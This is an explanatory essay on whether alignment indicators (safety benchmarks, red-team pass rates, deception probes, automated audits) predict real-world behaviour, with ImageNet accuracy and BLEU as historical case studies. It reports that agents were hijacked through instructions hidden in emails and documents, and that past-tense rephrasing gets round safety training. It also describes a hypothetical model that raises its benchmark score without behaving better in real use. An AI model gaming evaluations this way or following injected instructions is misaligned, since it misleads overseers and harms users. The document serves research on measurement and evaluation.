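# Have intermediate indicators of alignment progress predicted anything that mattered?

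## What an indicator of alignment progress is and what it would have to predict

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend, and in particular to stop capable systems from deceiving people or resisting correction. Researchers judge their progress mostly by indicators. An indicator is a quantity they measure because they think it tracks an outcome that is slower to appear, rarer or harder to measure. The outcome is what people care about, such as how often a model misbehaves in real use or how often attackers succeed against it. Surrogate endpoints in medicine work the same way. Researchers measure blood pressure in a drug trial because strokes take years to occur.

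AI developers and legislators now rely on these indicators. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this on a set of alignment evaluations and a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, writes that the field can already measure the alignment of production models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that such laws often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid.

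### Why researchers settle for indicators

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so small tests often miss it. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests will miss the problem 99 times in 100, but a service that handles a billion requests will produce it about a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using a different indicator, the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour. It extrapolates from the largest of those probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries.

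Other outcomes come too late to inform decisions. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, and a researcher comparing two training methods wants an answer within a week. Some outcomes have no track record. Much of the field's worry is about systems whose work people can no longer check, and *Alignment is not solved* concedes that many current methods would not work the same way for such systems, because they depend on people reading and understanding what a model produces.

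When Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025, it defended rough numbers on practical grounds. It argued that researchers struggle to make progress on a concern they can't measure, and that even a coarse score helps them decide where to work.

### The main indicators in use

Benchmark scores are the most familiar indicator of alignment progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. JailbreakBench, for example, consists of requests for harmful help, and a second language model marks each reply unsafe if it contains specific harmful details. Across 13 open models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that an average of 20.1% of replies were marked unsafe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% similarly reduce safety to a pass rate.

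A red-team pass rate comes from deliberate attacks on a model by people or programs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the emails, documents and code that the agents read. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, succeeding in 0.5% of those against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

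Reward-model accuracy measures how well one component of training works. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then use its output as the score when they train a chatbot further. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives a reward model more than two candidate answers to a prompt and counts how often it scores the correct one highest.

Probe accuracy measures how well a small classifier, called a probe, detects a property such as deception inside a model. Researchers train the probe on the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, which is roughly the chance that the probe scores a dishonest example above an honest one. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of neutral turns, however, the probe caught 18.9% of the transcripts that contained falsification.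 At that threshold, a service with a million neutral turns a day would still get 10,000 false alarms daily.

Petri produces an automated-audit score. An auditor model invents the users and tools of a scenario and tries to get the target model to misbehave, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception. Lower scores are better. In the first published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15 for overall misaligned behaviour and GPT-4o scored above 0.4. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since.

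These indicators can move in different directions, even for one model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report on tests and risks published with the model), Anthropic reports its best result to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark and a slight regression on the automated audit.

### What "predict" can mean

Predictive validity is the degree to which an indicator agrees with an outcome measured later. The idea comes from the social sciences, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) lists it among seven kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames it as the practical question of whether a score predicts performance in deployment. Benchmark developers often leave that question for later. For example, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a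 benchmark covering 37 behaviours, leaves comparing its scores with incident reports and user complaints to future work.

An indicator can agree with an outcome in three ways, and it may manage one without the others.

The least demanding prediction is about order, that the systems that score better will later behave better. That is enough for a customer who has to pick one model out of several. The usual measure is rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same systems and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) for *n* systems without ties, where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. The formula uses only ranks, so a model ten times worse than the one ranked above it counts the same as a model that is slightly worse. With few systems, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Four models can be ordered in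 24 ways, so an indicator unrelated to later behaviour has a one in 24 chance of a perfect correlation.

Tracking a change is harder than ordering models. When a method, such as a new round of training, improves the indicator, the outcome has to improve too. Alignment researchers need this whenever they use an indicator to choose between methods. An indicator that orders models perfectly may still fail to track changes, as an invented example with four models shows.

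| Model | Benchmark failures | Misbehaviour per million real conversations | Benchmark failures after D's retraining | Misbehaviour after D's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20 | 4% | 20 |
| B | 8% | 50 | 8% | 50 |
| C | 12% | 90 | 12% | 90 |
| D | 20% | 300 | 3% | 300 |

At the start the two orders match and the rank correlation is 1. Then D's developer trains it on prompts like those in the benchmark. D learns to refuse prompts in that style, and its benchmark failures fall from 20% to 3%, but its users write in other styles and notice no difference. D now has the best score but still has the worst record. Its two ranks differ by 3 and those of the other models by 1 each, so Σ*d*² is 12 and the correlation drops to −0.2. This mechanism is realistic enough, since according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, just putting a harmful request into the past tense can get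 round a model's safety training.

What happened to D is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because work on an indicator can also improve the outcome, at least for a while. Over-optimisation begins when further pressure keeps raising the indicator while the outcome stalls or gets worse. For a given indicator, that point can be found only by measuring it.

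*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) comes fairly close to testing whether an indicator tracks later results. It ranks reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, then ranks them again by the results when they are used to pick the best of several answers or to train a chatbot. Two comparison benchmarks had Spearman correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 with the later results, and the new benchmark had correlations of 0.26 and 0.37. These are low for a measure whose purpose is to improve the finished chatbot. They also come from one set of tasks, and *RewardBench 2* cautions that such correlations depend on the choice of tasks.

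Forecasting a rate is the most demanding use of an indicator. A developer about to serve a billion requests needs to know whether to expect ten serious failures or ten thousand, and can't learn that from a ranking of models. In the table, model A fails 4% of the benchmark and misbehaves in 0.002% of real conversations. Audit scores have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says they are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. In another post, Anthropic urges similar caution about the frequencies it reports for individual failures, because its auditors were looking for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

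Converting a test result into a rate also requires knowing how often the tested situation comes up. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse by the share of such requests among real chatbot queries. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference in failures. Sexual requests make up 5.93% of real queries and self-harm requests 0.05%. The model would therefore fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 total queries and a sexual request about once in 110, a difference of about 800 times. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. Even the corrected figures assume that real requests are as easy or hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

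### Which outcomes count

The most direct outcome for an indicator to predict is how a model behaves in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. An indicator could also predict the results of attacks by motivated people, who adapt to the defence in a way that a fixed list of prompts does not, or people's judgements of the finished system, such as readers' assessments of a translation. Real incidents are another outcome, though a short list of incidents may only mean that few people reported any.

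The same result can be an indicator in one comparison and an outcome in another. The result of the prompt-injection competition is an outcome for someone checking a developer's automated attack suite against it, but an indicator for someone who wants to know how well thieves will do against next year's agents. In each comparison, the outcome is whichever is closer to real use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats deployed behaviour as a function of the model's weights, the scaffolding around the model (prompt, memory, tools) and the context in which people use it. Most alignment tests examine single responses, so they leave out much of the scaffolding and nearly all of the context.

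Agreement between two benchmarks is weak evidence for either, because the second is not much closer to actual use than the first and both may share a flaw. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and looked at which pairs of benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because both use a language model as judge.

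Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often disagree. Desai and colleagues found that rank correlations between refusal benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative, though they add that refusal may have several dimensions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. Scoring rules mattered a great deal. One benchmark's scorer marked 97% of a set of replies unsafe, while another's marked about 12% of the same replies unsafe.

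*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) provides some evidence that scores on different alignment evaluations share a common structure. It compares a small number of models on 33 varied evaluations and finds that the shared structure is concentrated in certain subsets of the tests. A general disposition to behave well would produce this pattern, but so would similar training data or general capability. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at what the models do outside the tests.

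## ImageNet accuracy and performance on new images

The best-documented success of an intermediate indicator comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "giant schnauzer". For a decade after a neural network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, researchers judged new models largely by the share of ImageNet test images each model labelled correctly.

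Because everyone used the same test images, many researchers suspected that some of the gains would not carry over to new images. Someone who tries a hundred settings and keeps the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck on those images. After ten years of this, scores could have kept rising while the models got no better at recognising other photographs.

### A rebuilt test set

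Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the steps that had produced the original test set. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. The researchers mixed in some original test images so that they could match the new set to the old on selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image. The new set had ten images per class. The researchers also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes.

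Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. On the competition's more lenient measure, where the correct label only has to be among a model's top five guesses, the drop equaled about five years of progress.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new images. AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets, and a later network, ResNet-152, ranked 21st on both. Accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points. A model with 60% on the old images would therefore get about 46% on the new ones, and each additional 10 points on the old images corresponded to about 11 on the new ones.

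That slope is strong evidence against the suspicion that tuning inflated the scores. If it had, accuracy should have dropped most for later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, but it dropped slightly less for them than for earlier ones. Chance can't explain the drop either, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

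Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. They built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, favouring images that more workers had selected. The models averaged 3 points below their original accuracy on one set and 2 points above it on the other. All the images had correct labels, yet accuracy on the hardest and easiest of the three new sets differed by 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers judged each image, which gives only a noisy estimate of its selection frequency. The Flickr candidates were generally less clear than the images ImageNet had kept, so a high estimate was often partly luck, and the matched set came out harder than intended.

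An 83% score therefore said little about how often a model would be right on other photographs, but its rank was reliable. Recht and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how that can happen, while warning that it is only an illustration. Suppose each model has a skill *s* and each image a difficulty *τ*, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the model's accuracy over the whole test set is

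Φ( (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1) ).

Harder images raise *μ* and lower every model's accuracy, but more skilled models still score higher than less skilled ones. This result depends on describing each model's skill with a single number. If one model were better at judging shapes and another at exploiting backgrounds, a new set of images could reverse their order.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each as a dot, with accuracy on images like its training images on the horizontal axis and accuracy after a distribution shift on the vertical axis. A distribution shift is a difference between the images in the first test and those the model is later given.

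Both axes use a probit scale, which applies the inverse of Φ to each accuracy. It puts 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2, so a one-point gain in accuracy takes up more distance on the axis near the top of the range than in the middle. In the skill model above, each probit accuracy is a linear function of *s*, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. The real dots also often fell very close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the vertical values that the line accounts for.

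| Training images | New images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from camera traps | Cameras in other places | 0.881 after pretraining on ImageNet, 0.536 without |
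| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from several hospitals | Slides from another hospital | No clear line |

The hospital case (a dataset called Camelyon17) is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues could partly explain why the linear relationship failed under random noise. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93. But they had no general theory of why the relationship held under fog and not under noise, so researchers could not tell in advance whether it would hold under a new kind of shift.

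### Effective robustness

The line also gives researchers a baseline. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Some or all of that gain may simply come from the model being more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

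*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and *β*(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. By the formula of Recht and colleagues, a model with 80% on the old images should get about 69% on the new ones. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is about 3 points.

They measured this for 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them more robust. On the rebuilt test set, hardly any technique raised a model above the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data, and their gains were small, at 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for some networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below the line.

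Before this, researchers had often measured robustness by adding blur, noise or artificial snow to existing test images. Effective robustness to these corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt test set, so measuring it added little to what ordinary accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues found larger gains on some other shifts. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one method that trains on heavily altered images scored 11.2 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted. Models trained to resist deliberate manipulation of their inputs were also unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames. However, they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still did worse on one video test than models without this training.

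### Practical datasets

All of these tests measure how well models recognise familiar classes in new images. In practice, people often take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further for their own task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, did this with 19 models on six datasets collected for practical purposes. Across all the models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results, but the relationship nearly vanished among models above 70% on ImageNet, where most later progress took place.

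| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The correlations are low partly because the weaker models were left out, and a narrower range of accuracies tends to lower a correlation. The tiny slopes are harder to dismiss. Nearly every model scored above 98.5% on the satellite task, which left little room for improvement, but the eye-disease task still had room. Altering the colours and geometry of the training images raised the eye-disease score by about 3 points on the table's scale, while ten more points of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of only about 0.1 points.

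An earlier study co-written by Kornblith had found consistent gains on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues reproduced its CIFAR-10 result with their own set-up, which suggests that the choice of datasets explains the different findings. All 12 came from the web, as ImageNet did. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that six well-known algorithms brought similar gains on ImageNet and on ImageNot, an alternative image dataset. Progress on ImageNet seems to have carried over well to other web images, but much less reliably to images from microscopes and clinics. For every practical dataset except the satellite one, a model's average score on the other practical datasets gave information about its result that ImageNet accuracy did not.

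### When the line reverses

Better accuracy on familiar images sometimes goes with worse accuracy on new ones. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the same hospital slides. They took ten trained networks and retrained only the final layer of each, many times and for different lengths of time. Within most networks, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The differences were small under ordinary training and obvious when the researchers trained the networks to rely on different features of the images. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

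The correlation can turn negative when a shortcut works in one set of images and misleads in another. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model that relies on grass to identify cows will score well on similar photographs but poorly on photographs of cows on a beach. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

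Earlier studies could miss this because they mostly compared different network designs, which tend to learn similar things. When Teney and colleagues pooled their own networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes through the data, the reversals disappeared from their plot too. The earlier studies left out comparisons between versions of the same network at different points in training, which a developer makes when deciding when to stop. On these datasets, the version with the best accuracy on familiar data would often be the wrong one to keep.

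Knowing about such a failure before labelling any new images would help. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on unlabelled images from how often pairs of models agree about them. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for doing this, found that they fail when groups within the data carry strong misleading shortcuts, which is where a warning would be most useful.

### Language models

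Language model scores now raise the same suspicion, because the models train on so much of the internet that their training data may include the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, in one large training corpus. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested whether this affects rankings by comparing 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972.

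These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they may have kept their order only because they had all been exposed to the questions to a similar degree. Rankings did change when a model had been deliberately trained on the test questions. Xiao and Cheng paraphrased the questions in a mathematics benchmark, and a model they knew had been trained on the originals fell 17 places. In *CoEval* (2026), a small model that had memorised 200 science questions scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

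Changing the format affects models less evenly than paraphrasing did. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 mechanical ways. Most frontier models still performed well, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

Language models show a similar relationship. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction error on general text with error on specific tasks across more than 6,000 saved versions of models, and found that the two followed a smooth curve. Changing a model's size or design hardly moved the curve, but changing the training data moved it a lot. Training data was also the main thing that lifted image models above their line, so an indicator that works for models with similar training data may be misleading when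 the data differ.

### Why this indicator held

The wide range of models made their ranking on new images easier to predict. Recht and colleagues tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 21% to 83%, and a moderately harder test is unlikely to reorder models that far apart. ImageNet accuracy could distinguish one generation of models from the next, but it was little help in choosing between models with similar scores. The model that ranked first on the original test came third on the new images, and the model that ranked fourth came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images.

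The outcome was also very close to the indicator, since both were counts of correct labels on web photographs. ImageNet accuracy was a worse predictor of how the same networks did on a different task. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compared networks' judgments with people's ratings of how much a distorted image differs from the original. Agreement rose with ImageNet accuracy at first and then fell, and shallow or briefly trained networks matched people best.

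Years of competition put less pressure on the test set than they might seem to, because researchers used it to choose between models and trained those models on other images. Recht and colleagues suggest that this left too few distinct models for anyone to exploit the test's quirks by choosing among them. By contrast, the language model that fell 17 places had trained on the same test used to score it.

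Finally, nobody chose the new photographs to make the models fail. Miller and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of data, that models stay close to the line when the data shifts in a random direction unrelated to the models. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, two models with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy on the shifted data.

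## BLEU scores and the quality of translations

Every year since 2007, machine translation researchers have compared their main indicator, BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), with the outcome, people's judgements of translation quality, usually on new texts and new systems. A program calculates BLEU by counting the phrases that a machine's translation shares with a person's. ImageNet accuracy and its outcome were both counts of correct labels, but BLEU can give a good translation a low score because it is worded differently from the person's.

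### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU at IBM because human evaluations could take months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

BLEU measures closeness by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Suppose the human reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday morning" and the machine writes "The committee will publish the report on Friday". Seven of the machine's eight words count as matches. "The" occurs twice in its version but only once in the reference, so the second one doesn't count. Without this rule, a system could score well by repeating common words. Of the machine's two-word runs, 5 out of 7 match, as do 3 of its 6 three-word runs and 1 of its 5 four-word runs. BLEU takes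 the geometric mean of these four fractions:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5.

Very short translations could still score too high, since a translation of only "on Friday" would match perfectly on one- and two-word runs. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. For a translation of *c* words and a reference of *r* words, the penalty is 1 if *c* is greater than *r* and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. Here the penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or about 0.88, which lowers the score to 0.44. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and call this 44 points.

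"On Friday morning the panel will release its findings" would be a reasonable translation too, but it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so it scores zero. Papineni and colleagues expected such errors to average out. BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, and can use several references with different wordings.

They tested the score on Chinese news stories that three commercial programs and two people had translated into English. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points fit a straight line. Unlike rank correlations, they depend on the size of the differences between scores.

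BLEU also ranked two closely matched programs in the right order. But there were only five translators, and their scores fell into two groups, with 0.05 to 0.09 for the programs and 0.19 and 0.26 for the people. A score that only separated people from programs would also have had a high correlation.

### Systems that BLEU misjudged

In 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared seven entries that translated Arabic into English. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) explains that English speakers had produced this entry by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same translated texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise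 BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning a translation preserved among those six entries, but 14% when the edited entry was included.

One sentence in the test was about an Iranian official who "would boycott" a conference. The edited entry used "will not attend", which reduced its matching phrases, but the judges gave it fours and fives. The entry with the second-best BLEU score had about as many matching phrases for this sentence, but it omitted the boycott, and the judges gave it twos and threes.

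Callison-Burch and colleagues found a similar problem with Systran, a commercial program that used rules written by people. They trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's, then had three judges rate 300 sentences from each. The judges rated Systran far better than its BLEU score suggested. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems built on different principles. They also suggested revisiting ideas that had failed to raise BLEU scores, since some might have improved translations.

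BLEU's validity later changed, though its formula hardly did. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) cites a 2018 review by Ehud Reiter, which found that BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low for most years up to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems were still competing. By 2016 few of these systems remained, and judges mostly preferred the statistical ones. Neural networks then took over, and most metrics correlated well with human ratings of their translations. If that explanation is right, BLEU became a better indicator largely because the systems it misjudged had dropped out.

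### Outliers and small gains

Some of those high correlations were misleading. Suppose people give four systems scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is zero. Adding a much worse fifth system, which people score 40 and the metric scores 10, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric still doesn't help to choose between the four good systems.

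Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in data from 2019. They treated a system as an outlier if its human score was unusually far from the median, and calculated each correlation with and without the outliers. They ignored the metric's scores when choosing which systems to remove, because a large difference between a system's metric score and its human score may be evidence of the metric's errors.

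| Languages | Metric | Correlation, all systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-1, which compares meaning with the reference | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to German | YiSi-2, which compares meaning with the original text | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian to English | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |

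Two outliers among the 22 English-to-German systems accounted for all of YiSi-2's apparent validity and masked most of the difference between BLEU and YiSi-1. Outliers don't always matter, as the Lithuanian figures show, so researchers have to check each case for their effect.

The organisers of the 2019 comparison noticed that correlations sometimes fell to zero or below among the four best systems, which suggested that metrics failed on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues think much of this was noise. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, though the groups share three systems. They found the same instability among small groups of similar systems at every level of quality.

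Researchers mostly used BLEU to show that a new method beat an old one, typically by one or two points. Mathur and colleagues found that with a difference of that size, people judged the higher-scoring system to be better only about half the time. Even with a difference of three to five points, people judged the two systems to be similar in quality about a quarter of the time. When BLEU showed no significant difference, people still preferred one of the systems half the time. Checking a second metric would catch only some of these errors, because more than half of the wrong decisions made with any one of five metrics were also made with the other four.

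### The yearly metrics task

The 2019 data came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has run a translation contest since 2005. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) reports that about 10 to 15 groups entered each year at first. WMT added a contest for metrics in 2007. Each year, the competing systems translate the same texts, people rate the translations, and developers submit their metrics' scores for the same translations. The organisers then measure how well each metric agrees with the human ratings. In 2026, the provisional leaderboard shown to entrants used annotations from a simple baseline, so entrants could not tune their entries to the human ratings (WMT, 2026).

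In 2019, WMT annotators moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well a translation conveyed the meaning, and WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. By 2025, annotators for most languages first marked each error and then gave an overall score, with 33 meaning "flawed" and 66 "good" (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

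WMT has also changed how it scores the metrics. It began with Spearman's rank correlation, which heavily penalized metrics for swapping two nearly equal systems. In 2014 it moved to Pearson's correlation, which has the outlier problem described above. From 2021 to 2023 it counted how many pairs of systems a metric put in the right order. It now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain the difference between two systems is. A metric does well if its scores give about as much confidence as the human ratings do that one system is better than the other.

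The ratings that WMT collected also became training data. COMET-22, for example, is a neural network trained largely on ratings from 2017 to 2019 to predict the score people would give a translation. Other metrics had beaten BLEU in every round, but it remained the standard in research papers, and Papineni and colleagues received a Test-of-Time award in 2018. In 2020, Mathur and colleagues urged researchers to stop using BLEU. By 2022, trained metrics were among the leaders, including COMETKiwi, which did not need a human reference.

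### The 2025 results

In 2025, several trained metrics did worse than BLEU. The table gives results from Lavie and colleagues, averaged over 14 language pairs. The first two columns of numbers show soft pairwise accuracy in comparing whole systems, and the last shows accuracy in comparing translations of the same passage.

| Metric | All systems | Without systems likely to be tuned on metrics | Single passages |
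|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for a score | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, asked for a score | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Control that sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

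The two controls are deliberately given incomplete input. One scores each translation without access to the translation itself, so its 0.509 is roughly what a useless metric gets when comparing systems. COMETKiwi, a leading metric in 2022, scored only slightly higher, and lower than the other control, which has no access to the original text. Its 2022 results were therefore a very poor guide to how well it would compare systems in 2025.

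General-purpose language models were the best at evaluating whole systems but poor at comparing translations of a single passage. A metric's validity therefore depended on what it was used for as well as on the year. GPT-4.1 would have been a good choice for a developer deciding between two systems, while YiSi-1 was better for picking the best translation of a paragraph.

Lavie and colleagues don't know why the older metrics did so well. They had chosen harder texts, longer passages and more varied languages than in earlier years, any of which could have hurt metrics trained on older data. They repeated the comparison with the simpler count of correctly ordered pairs and got almost the same ranking, so the new scoring method does not explain the result.

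BLEU measures how close a translation is to a human reference, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better translation once machines can beat the reference. For English to Russian, human evaluators ranked the professional reference translation only between 9th and 11th of 19. BLEU's agreement with human judgments was about 0.15 lower in the three language pairs with weak references than in those where the reference ranked first.

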